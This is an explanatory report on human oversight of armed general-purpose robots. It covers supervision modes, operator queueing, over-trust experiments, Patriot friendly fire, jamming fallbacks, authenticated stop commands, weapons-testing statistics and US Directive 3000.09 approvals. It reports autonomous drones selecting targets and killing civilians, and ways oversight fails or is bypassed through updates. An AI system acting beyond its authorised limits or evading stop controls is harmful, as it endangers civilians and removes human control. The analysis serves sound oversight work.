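A person can supervise an armed robot by approving each attack, by watching it and stopping it when necessary, or by setting limits before it starts. Military writers often describe the person as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes that these aren't agreed legal categories.

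| | Approving each attack | Watching, with power to stop | Setting limits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The proposed target, perhaps as one image with a label | Live video and the robot's status | Maps and intelligence from before the mission |
| Time to decide | As long as the target stays within reach | The gap between target selection and firing, perhaps a few seconds | Hours or days, but before anyone knows which targets will appear |
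| If nobody answers | The robot doesn't attack | The robot attacks | The robot attacks whatever fits the limits, because it never asks |

The last row matters most when the radio fails. If a robot attacks unless it receives an order to stop and that order is lost, the robot attacks as if the supervisor had approved. Designers can give the supervisor more time by making the robot announce a target and wait ten seconds, but the target may use that time to reach cover or shoot.

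Weapons that operate within limits set in advance have probably already killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, about two years ago and killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI identified the targets and that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. If his account is right, humans decided only where and when to strike.

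Having a human operator choose the area doesn't protect civilians if the choice is bad. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India, relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that operators directed the drone to the station and its software then picked the exact target, probably some propane tanks.

### What the two standards leave undefined

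American policy requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the policy does not specify what level is appropriate or who decides. According to Just Security, the United States explained in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a military uses the weapon. This is a fair point about a gun that has seconds to stop a missile, but a general-purpose robot may need a different level for each of its tasks, and the policy gives no method for choosing those levels.

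Many states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", and Human Rights Watch wants a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without it. The group argues that "control" covers both the mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The Pentagon deleted several uses of the word when it revised its directive in 2023, and an official explained that it had raised questions about what control meant and how it differed from judgement. "Meaningful" has no agreed definition either, and the phrase doesn't specify how much time the person must have, what they must be able to see, or whether limits set before launch count as control.

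The main disagreement behind the two phrases is whether those advance limits are enough. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that talk of a "loop" falsely implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons don't have. People exercise judgement when they authorise force, before anyone deploys the weapon. That is true of an artillery shell, which nobody can call back, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two. The robot at the junction could still be acting on the commander's judgement 11 hours later.

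An army could make either phrase testable by setting minimums, such as 60 seconds to decide, two independent views of the target and a link that worked within the past five seconds. The figures would be debatable, but a supervisor could tell whether the army was meeting them.

### Fifty seconds for each decision

Suppose one supervisor handles 12 robots, and each sends six requests an hour. That makes 72 requests an hour, or one every 50 seconds.

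The supervisor can't use all 50 seconds, because requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each decision takes $s$ seconds, the average wait before the supervisor even looks at a request is

$$W = \frac{\rho s}{2(1-\rho)}, \qquad \rho = \frac{s}{50},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the supervisor's time that decisions take up. At 30 seconds a decision, the average wait is about 23 seconds. At 40 seconds it is 80 seconds, and at 45 seconds it is more than three minutes. At 50 seconds the queue keeps growing. A supervisor who takes more care therefore makes every other robot wait longer, and the easiest way to clear the queue is to approve requests without studying them.

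Robots that change tasks add to the supervisor's workload. A supervisor of 12 identical guns answers the same kind of question 72 times an hour. With 12 general-purpose robots, the first request may be to shoot a man carrying a rifle, the second to move a truck for an ambulance and the third to enter a damaged house. Each decision depends on different facts and rules, and the supervisor can't know which kind of request will come next. If it takes 20 seconds per request to work out what the robot is doing and which rules apply, that alone takes 24 minutes of every hour.

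An army could assign fewer robots to each person or send requests to specialists, but either would take more people. It could also let robots take low-risk actions without approval. If that left each robot making two requests an hour, about weapons, vehicles or entering homes, the supervisor would have an average of 150 seconds for each request. Approving a whole mission plan at once, as with Scout AI's Fury, would further reduce the number of decisions.

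Armies may also solve the problem by asking people less often about targets. The Russian magazine Expert reported in November 2026 that the more drones one operator handles, the more often the operator has to leave decisions to the onboard AI.

### Experiments on over-reliance

Even a supervisor with enough time may accept the machine's answer. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 people in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A humanlike robot then gave its opinion, after which they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

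The robot's opinions were random, though participants didn't know this. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but when the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. This happened even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children.

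Trained people did much better in a different test. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

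In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets also switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested, while testing made little difference to the public.

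The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because it appears to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. Rejecting good advice can still be deadly, as it was when the crew of the Vincennes disregarded their ship's own data. The two groups took the test three years apart, so military training may not explain the whole difference between them.

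The experiments' results probably differ so sharply because participants had different evidence to check. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare the visible shapes with a guide. In Holbrook's experiment, the mark had disappeared, so they had only their memory and the robot's answer. A supervisor who sees only the robot's label and a blurred image is closer to Holbrook's participants. A second camera or a report from a nearby soldier would therefore help more than a reminder to be careful.

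Expertise also seems to reduce over-reliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found over-reliance and four that didn't. The evidence of over-reliance was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own field. But the supervisor of a general-purpose robot will often have to judge tasks outside their field. An infantry sergeant may judge an ambush well but not know whether a damaged house will collapse.

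In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a military field study, no participant with a robot adviser reported following it blindly, and several said they didn't trust a computer's morals. That is mildly reassuring, but people may not notice how much advice affects them. They could also scrutinize a robot less if it were more accurate. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors from over-reliance when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

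### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22 March, a battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, according to The Register (2004), two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier. Fox News reports that another battery mistakenly tracked a third fighter, whose pilot bombed the battery's radar.

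The crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were defending themselves, because the system had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at a radar. Aviation Week reported that US Central Command blamed the Tornado's identification transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British defence minister also cited the failed identification system, and said the troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology to make decisions and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

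The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, criticised how the Army had set up its 40 Patriot batteries. MIT Technology Review quotes its finding that "the operating protocol was largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the system. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that operators should have had more say in choosing targets. It still called the Patriot a "substantial success", because the batteries had apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Heavy automation suits defence against a barrage of missiles, but there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles over Iraq.

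An Army briefing had already recommended manual operation and said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In air defence, an autonomous fire unit is usually a battery working without contact with its headquarters. The advice therefore applies to the junction too, because a robot that loses its link can no longer receive information from others about who is on the road.

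### Reports of 20-second approvals

In April 2024 the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the outlets that staff sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to verify each target independently.

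Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the account of seconds-long approvals was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, giving each analyst more time might have changed little, because the risk came from the orders. A supervisor at the junction could likewise study every request carefully and still approve bad shots if the army had told them to accept a 60% match.

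### How jamming affects supervision

Partial jamming can be as dangerous as a complete loss of signal, because the supervisor may keep receiving old or blurred images. If the video is three seconds late, a man running at five metres a second is 15 metres from where he appears to be.

Jamming can also cut off many robots at once. If the supervisor's 12 robots lose contact for ten minutes, about 12 requests pile up. At 30 seconds a decision, the supervisor needs about 15 minutes to clear that backlog while new requests arrive. By then, many of the old requests will no longer matter.

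In Ukraine, armies have responded to jamming by giving drones more autonomy. Expert, citing Reuters, describes Ukrainian drones that keep a chosen target in view and continue towards it after the link fails. In Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their course without a signal, according to Just Security. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U goes further and can select targets without an operator. Jamming creates pressure to let drones both finish attacks that a person chose and choose new ones, although the two are very different.

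Someone other than the enemy can also break the link. In a November 2026 column in the Ukrainian outlet Obozrevatel, Roman Yanenko writes that on 14 October Ukrainian troops found that Starshield satellite terminals, the military version of Starlink, disconnected above about 160 kilometres an hour. Ten days later the defence ministry reported stable connections at more than 400 kilometres an hour. Yanenko argues that such episodes push Ukraine towards weapons that don't need a link.

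There don't seem to be good public figures on how often or for how long jamming cuts off armed robots. Both sides also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't block. A cable would suit the robot at the junction because it mostly stays in one place, although a passing vehicle could cut it.

### Four fallbacks at the junction

A fallback is what a robot does automatically when it loses contact. The table applies the four main options to the junction.

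| Fallback | What the robot does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Freezes where it is | It may block the road or leave the truck somewhere dangerous |
| Return | Goes back to the unit | It abandons the junction, and jamming may also have taken away its satellite position |
| Hold fire | Keeps watching and moving but doesn't shoot | Enemy fighters can walk past |
| Continue under the last order | Keeps selecting targets within its limits | The road may have filled with civilians since the commander gave the order |

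An enemy can trigger whatever the robot is set to do when it loses communications by jamming its link. If the robot holds fire, the enemy can jam it just before attacking. If it keeps shooting, the enemy can jam it when refugees are on the road, so that nobody can correct a mistake.

The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense directive explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and engaging new targets when communications failed. The 2023 version omits that sentence, but the rule partly survives in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is still limited to targets that an operator has selected. A robot that switches to choosing its own targets when the link drops has an autonomous mode and generally needs senior approval.

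If the link drops at a junction that civilians use, the best fallback for the rifle is to hold fire. The unit could lose the junction as a result, so it should keep soldiers close enough to defend it. The robot might be allowed to finish an attack on a fighter whom the supervisor selected just before the link dropped, but only within a few seconds, because the fighter could surrender or a child could run in front of him. An expiry time on each approval would enforce that limit.

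Even if the robot holds fire, stopping the truck can be dangerous. Suppose the link fails at night while the robot is turning the truck around, and the robot stops it sideways across the road with its lights off. A bus approaches at 80 km/h. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking, the driver needs about 83 metres to stop, but dipped headlights may not show an unlit truck until it is about 60 metres away. The robot should instead finish the turn, park off the road and switch on the hazard lights.

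An army therefore needs a separate fallback for each kind of action, and the right one may depend on how long the link has been down. The junction robot could hold fire immediately and complete any vehicle movement it had begun. If the link stayed down for an hour, it could lock its rifle and wait. Going home would still be a poor choice, because an armed robot would be walking unsupervised towards soldiers who might not recognise it.

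### Stop commands

A supervisor also needs a way to stop the robot while the link still works. The U.S. Department of Defense requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, along with protection against interference by unauthorised people. The directive doesn't specify how a weapon should check that a stop command is genuine. A common method in computer security would work as follows:

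1. The supervisor's console writes a message containing the robot's identity, the command and a number that goes up each time.
2. The console uses a secret key to calculate a code from the whole message, and sends both.
3. The robot uses its own key to check the code. If anyone has changed the message, the check fails.
4. The robot rejects any number it has already seen, so an enemy can't record a real "stop" and replay it during an attack.
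5. The robot obeys and sends back a signed confirmation. Without one, the supervisor has to assume that the robot is still active.

None of this helps if a jammer blocks the message. The army could instead require the robot to receive regular signed "continue" messages to keep its permission to shoot, so that it loses permission when they stop. If the messages were due every two seconds, every brief dropout would disarm the robot, but if they were due every 60 seconds, it could empty a magazine and walk more than 80 metres after the supervisor had tried to stop it.

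Strict authentication could also prevent people without credentials from stopping the robot when it malfunctions. A soldier standing beside it may not have the supervisor's console, so the robot should have a physical switch that disables the rifle. An enemy who got close enough could use the switch too, but an unnecessary stop is usually less harmful than a robot that nobody nearby can stop.

The robot also needs separate commands to cease fire, stop moving and shut down. If the only command cuts all power, a supervisor who uses it to prevent a bad shot might also send a robotic truck rolling downhill out of control.

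## Testing a machine that has too many uses to test

An army that has given its robot filters, locks and a supervisor still has to find out whether they work. With a ship's gun, testers can vary the speed, height and direction of incoming targets and cover much of what the gun will face. A general-purpose robot can combine vehicles, weapons, places and tasks in too many ways for anyone to try each combination enough times to learn how often it goes wrong.

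### What a test has to show

Testers have to show that the same software, at the same settings, both does its task and stays within its limits. If they tested these separately, they could pass a robot that stays within nearly all its limits because it never moves, or one that keeps enemy fighters out of a junction by shooting everyone there.

A limit can also work as specified and still be the wrong limit. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) distinguishes verification, which checks a machine against its written specification, from validation, which checks whether the machine serves its purpose. The truck might pass verification because it never leaves its geofence, but fail validation because the geofence includes the entrance to a hospital.

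The Department of Defense wants "sufficient confidence" that its weapons will work in realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt. Its directive doesn't quantify "sufficient" and leaves officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

### The rule of three

Suppose the robot fails with an unknown probability $p$ each time testers try it. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers look for the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

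$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a robot's true failure rate were $3/n$, it would have about a 5% chance of completing $n$ independent trials without a failure. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. After $n$ clean trials, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$. To show with the same confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, they need about 3,000 clean trials.

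A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. In practice, engineers would fix the fault, and because the fix creates a new version of the robot, the count would restart from zero.

One failure in 1,000 decisions isn't a strict standard for a weapon. Twelve robots each making six decisions an hour would make 864 in a 12-hour shift, so at that rate they would average nearly one failure per shift. Showing that they fail less than once in a million decisions would take three million trials without a failure.

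The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If testers run all 3,000 on one dry afternoon with the same ten role players, they learn very little about how the robot would behave on a wet night.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose the robot can use eight vehicles and ten weapons, in six settings, on five kinds of mission. That gives

$$8 \times 10 \times 6 \times 5 = 2{,}400$$

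combinations. At 3,000 trials each, testing them separately would take 7.2 million trials. If a trial lasts ten minutes, one robot working without a break would need 137 years. A hundred robots would need about 16 months, and the developers would probably have replaced the software by then.

Each new skill requires more testing. A sixth kind of mission would add 480 combinations and 1.44 million trials, even if an army could teach it to the robot with only the 60 demonstrations that Foundation claims.

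The Pentagon's testers accept that they can't test everything. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the department's research and engineering office, describes comprehensive testing as "challenging" for many AI components and says that the methods and tools are still emerging. But 7.2 million is an overestimate, because it assumes that the result in one combination can't help predict the result in any other. Engineers can reduce the number in several ways.

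### Pooling results

The robot may drive a truck much the same way whichever weapon is in the back. If none of the options affected each other, testers could try each of the 29 vehicles, weapons, settings and missions separately, in only 87,000 trials.

Testing each part separately fails when the parts interact. A heavy machine gun's recoil can rock a light vehicle and spoil the next shot, and engine heat can interfere with a thermal camera. Interactions are especially hard to rule out when a single neural network handles driving, aiming and recognition, because it has no clean boundaries between those functions.

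Testers can also pool all the trials into one average. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, recommends combining data from separate test events to get more out of limited resources. If the trials are a random sample of the robot's expected uses, 3,000 without a failure would be enough to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses overall.

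A low average failure rate can hide a combination in which the robot often fails, though. Suppose the robot works perfectly in 2,399 combinations and fails every time in the last. If all 2,400 are equally common, its average failure rate is about 0.04%, which is below one in 1,000. A random sample of 3,000 trials would include no trials of the failing combination about 29% of the time.

### Covering every pair

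One or two conditions are enough to trigger many faults, so testers can choose set-ups that together include every pair of conditions. The robot's four lists contain 308 pairs, such as "truck and rifle" or "rifle and fog". Each set-up contains six pairs, and 80 well-chosen set-ups can cover all 308. Running 3,000 trials of each set-up takes 240,000 trials, which 100 robots could finish in about 17 days.

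The method assumes that no serious fault depends on three conditions occurring together. A robot might pass tests with the machine gun on a truck, the machine gun in rain and the truck in rain, but fail when all three are combined. The 80 set-ups include at most 320 of the 1,420 possible three-way combinations.

Testing also can't cover a situation that nobody listed. In the 2025 fiscal year, DOT&E often attached conditions to the test plans it approved. One common reason was that a plan didn't cover enough of the environments where troops would use the system, including arctic and tropical ones.

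### Simulation

Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. A computer that could run 1,000 ten-minute simulations at once would finish all 7.2 million trials in 50 days, without endangering anyone.

Some evidence suggests that even a crude simulator is useful. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who took 33 bugs from a robot's field test and reproduced all but one in a low-fidelity simulation. But they already knew which bugs they were looking for, which made the task easier than finding new ones.

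A simulator can reveal a failure only if it simulates the cause. A million runs without a failure would put the failure rate inside the simulator below three in a million, but if the simulator has no mud, the robot could still get stuck when it rains.

Enemy equipment is particularly hard to simulate because its owners keep it secret and change it. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* warns that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce validated, detailed models of them. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models validated by intelligence agencies. The office also urges investment in a "credible synthetic range capability" for autonomous systems, which suggests existing simulators are not good enough.

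Simulation is probably best used to search for failures. Testers can then repeat a sample of the runs with a real robot to confirm the failures and find out where the simulator is wrong.

### Proving the filter

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every situation in a model, not just a sample. Luckcuck explains that software built from explicit rules is much easier to check this way than a neural network. He recommends confining networks to the functions that need them and designing the rest of the system to contain their failures. Engineers could therefore prove that the safety filter works without proving that the neural network behind it does.

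Checking each limit against only the factors that affect it can greatly reduce the number of cases. Whether a vehicle can stop before a geofence depends on the vehicle and the ground, but hardly at all on the mission or the weapon, unless the weapon is very heavy. That leaves 48 cases instead of 2,400, and a proof can cover every speed and distance in each one.

The proof no longer applies if mud weakens the braking, a false satellite signal gives the wrong position, or the robot takes a tractor without a filter. The method also cannot cover many important limits. For example, nobody can write a complete formula for surrender.

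### When the enemy picks the conditions

All the trial counts above assume that the robot will meet roughly the conditions the testers chose, but an enemy will look for others. If the robot fails only when it fires through smoke from a moving truck, the enemy can make smoke, and a combination that was one in 2,400 on the test range may become the usual one at the junction.

In a June letter to the defence secretary, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons so that they kill civilians or friendly troops. The adversaries' aim might be to get host countries to restrict American bases, rather than to win the fight.

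An army can hire people to attack the robot and reward them for each failure they find. This is well worth doing, but it doesn't produce a failure rate, because the rule of three applies only to trials that represent future use, and attackers choose unusual ones. Even if they find no failures in a month, an enemy who captures a robot and studies it for a year may still find one.

### When the software changes

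Test results apply to the version tested. Retraining can change numbers throughout a neural network, so an update meant to improve the robot's driving could also change when it proposes to fire.

The Department of Defense requires further testing after a change, to make sure that critical safety features haven't degraded. Each new operating state, or condition the weapon can be in, may need its own tests. If a change affects how the weapon moves between states, the testing office can order the whole system to go through operational testing again. If each of the robot's 2,400 combinations counted as a state, there would be almost 5.8 million possible switches between them.

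The directive also requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly. Quick reprogramming helps against an enemy who adapts, but every change makes earlier test results less relevant. If developers updated the robot monthly, repeating the 17-day programme of pairs after each update would take more than half of every month.

Keeping the filter separate from the model helps because the filter's proof still holds after a model update. Testers could check the updated model by repeating a fixed set of old trials and adding new ones that the developers haven't seen. Without the new trials, developers could end up tuning the robot to pass the fixed set.

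Good records also help. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, since 8 September 2026 Pentagon software teams have had to record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. A person must also approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. A reviewer can check a change to a filter's code by reading it, but nobody can tell what has changed in a retrained network that way.

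### Setting out the argument

A safety case is a written argument that a machine is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. It links each claim to evidence and to the assumptions behind it. Part of a safety case for the junction robot might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The truck stays inside the geofence | A proof for the filter and braking tests on wet and dry ground | The position is accurate |
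| The robot's rifle fires only from its mount | Inspection of the lock and 3,000 attempts to fire the rifle off its mount | The robot can't find another rifle |
| The robot holds fire when the link drops | 3,000 trials with jamming | The enemy's jamming resembles the testers' |
| The robot doesn't shoot people who are surrendering | No adequate test, so the supervisor must select every target | The supervisor has a clear view and enough time |

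This layout makes weak points easy to see, such as the last row, where the army relies on a person because it has no good evidence about the machine. After an update, engineers can also use it to find which claims depended on the part they changed.

The people who write a safety case usually want the machine approved, which can make them careless. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. An independent team should therefore try to find flaws in the safety case.

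### What military tests have found

Even weapons with one main job often get incomplete tests. In the 2025 financial year, DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Its reasons for the lower ratings included a lack of operational testing before early fielding, too little data, and test versions that differed from those troops received. These problems would all be worse for a robot that gets frequent updates.

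The office was able to rate the operational effectiveness of 11 systems and found four effective. Over the previous nine years, it had found 89 of 167 effective. Eleven systems are too few to establish a decline, but both results suggest that realistic testing often finds serious problems.

There don't seem to be any public failure rates from operational tests of armed ground robots. The closest public evidence on whether an autonomous system stays within limits may still come from REBAR's simulated drone, which often marked targets near bystanders when it should not have.

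### Fewer testers, and fewer public results

The United States has cut its independent testing capacity while trying to field autonomous weapons faster. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cut by calling some of the office's functions redundant or non-essential.

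GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the US Congress's auditors, reports that the remaining staff took on more programmes, some outside their expertise. Civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 and had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's table, although other accounts give a higher starting figure. The land warfare team, which would presumably cover a robot like the one at the junction, went from 19 posts to four, then five.

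The office's oversight list also fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, partly because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route. Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons whichever route they take, but this office isn't checking the results for most of the fast-track programmes. The auditors warned that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults, but didn't confirm a case of this.

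By August 2026 the office had put its annual reports, including old ones, behind a login that requires a department identity card, so the public can now see less of the evidence. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Critics see an attempt to avoid scrutiny. The security concern is reasonable, because an enemy would want a list of untested cases, but it better justifies removing sensitive details than hiding whole reports. The watchdog POGO (2026) has archived copies.

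Project Agincourt, a new programme for autonomous weapons, would rely heavily on results in the field. Its leaders wrote in an October letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the Pentagon expands, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The letter gave no start date for operational testing. Combat is a realistic test, but it may provide better evidence about whether a robot can do its task than about whether it stays within its limits, because units are more likely to notice a failed mission than a shot at the wrong person.

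The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would create a robotics command with its own authority over operational tests, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. As of October, the command was only a proposal. It would understand the machines well, but it would also be testing weapons it wanted to use.

### Certifying a short list

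An army could certify a few combinations and lock the rest instead of testing them all. At the junction, the robot might need to work on foot or with one truck, carry one rifle, operate in three settings and perform two missions. That makes 12 configurations and 36,000 trials, which 20 robots could complete in under two weeks.

The Pentagon already approves some equipment in a similar way. Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone systems on 28 September 2026 that requires the armed services to rely on an existing safety review when a system, its set-up and its purpose are all unchanged, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. They need a new review only after a material change that brings a new risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that approving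 officials must use relevant test results from other agencies. This avoids repeated work, but somebody has to decide what counts as a material change. For the robot, any retraining of the shared network should count as one until tests show otherwise.

Testers no longer have to show that the robot performs well in the other 2,388 combinations, but they do have to show that it can't enter them. This is often easier, since one ignition lock can rule out every combination that uses a particular vehicle. The Department of Defense already tells commanders to use autonomous weapons consistently with their testing and certification. An order like that won't stop a robot from picking up a rifle it finds in a ditch, but blunt hands or a fixed mount might.

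An army can lock weapons and vehicles to keep a robot within its tested configurations, but it can't control the weather. If the unit has certified the robot for clear nights and fog rolls in, the robot is in an untested configuration. It therefore needs a way to detect changed conditions and a fallback, such as holding fire. The detector also needs testing, including against smoke that an enemy releases on purpose.

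Certification also takes away much of the versatility that the army paid for, at least at first. The army could recover some of it by testing and unlocking one configuration at a time. Allowing the robot to drive an ambulance on one type of mission, for example, would take another 3,000 clean trials for each setting.

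## National approval rules and suppliers' restrictions

Even when a robot tests well, officials must still approve the weapons and tasks it may be given. In the United States, they do this mainly under Directive 3000.09. Companies that sell robots and AI models sometimes add their own restrictions, which led to a public dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

### Directive 3000.09 as a procedure

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use, whether or not the force is lethal. It leaves out cyber tools, mines, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and unarmed platforms. An autonomous weapon that has no exemption goes through four steps:

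1. The armed service that wants the weapon submits it before formal development, which for most programmes begins after the preliminary design review.
2. Three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
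3. The service develops and tests the weapon.
4. Three officials must approve it again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research. They now look for results instead of plans. Operators must have adequate training, someone must be monitoring for changes in how and where the weapon is used, and lawyers must have finished a full review.

Fielding means any operational use, even of a prototype, but not exercises or experiments.

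The deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't define "urgent" or limit how long a waiver lasts. But other parts of it also require that the weapon be tested and its legality reviewed, so a waiver shouldn't remove those duties.

Whether a robot needs the senior review depends on its intended use. The table applies the exemptions to the robot at the junction.

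| Intended use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying ammunition, unarmed | No | The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms |
| Shooting only at people whom a supervisor has selected | No | It is semi-autonomous, provided that it has no autonomous mode |
| Shooting down drones that attack a driverless supply vehicle, with a supervisor able to intervene | No | Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles against equipment is exempt |
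| Jamming a drone's radio on its own initiative | No | Non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment is exempt |
| Selecting fighters itself, with a supervisor able to intervene | Yes | The targets are people |
| All of the above | Yes | One of its modes falls outside the exemptions |

The last row is reassuring, because an army can't avoid the review by pointing to the robot's harmless uses. But an army could buy the robot for the first four uses without any senior review, and then need only a software update to add the fifth. That update would require both approvals, but by then the army might own thousands of the robots and be reluctant to accept a refusal.

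### When the weapon or mission changes

The robot needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the original approval no longer covers them. For example, if the officials approve the robot to guard roads with a rifle and the army later wants it to search houses with a machine gun, it would probably need both approvals again, since house searches are a new mission in a new environment.

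The machine gun alone might not require review by the three senior officials, because a change of weapon isn't on that list. Lawyers would still have to review the modification. This omission matters much more for a robot that can switch weapons than for a missile, which comes with its warhead.

The directive doesn't define "substantially", so whether a change needs a new review depends largely on how broadly the officials wrote the first approval. An approval for "ground security with small arms" could cover years of changes without another review, while a narrow one could overwhelm the reviewers. If developers updated the robot every month and each update counted as a substantial change, the robot would need 24 senior reviews a year, with three approvals each.

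Approval is even harder when different machines share a control system. If one model runs a humanoid robot, a truck and a gun turret, retraining it changes the algorithms of all three. CSIS wants such software to count as a weapon system itself. That would at least give reviewers a single system to approve, but one bad update could then reopen the approval for a whole fleet.

A sergeant in the field could also give the robot a new mission in one sentence. The Department of Defense makes the commanders of its major regional and functional commands, who are far above the sergeant in the chain of command, responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exemptions without approval. The approval would be more useful if it listed the permitted weapons, vehicles, tasks and software version, and if locks on the robot enforced the list.

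### How the review works in practice

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials had repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could learn from a list of weapons and their approved targets. But the department could publish the number of approvals, rejections and waivers without revealing much.

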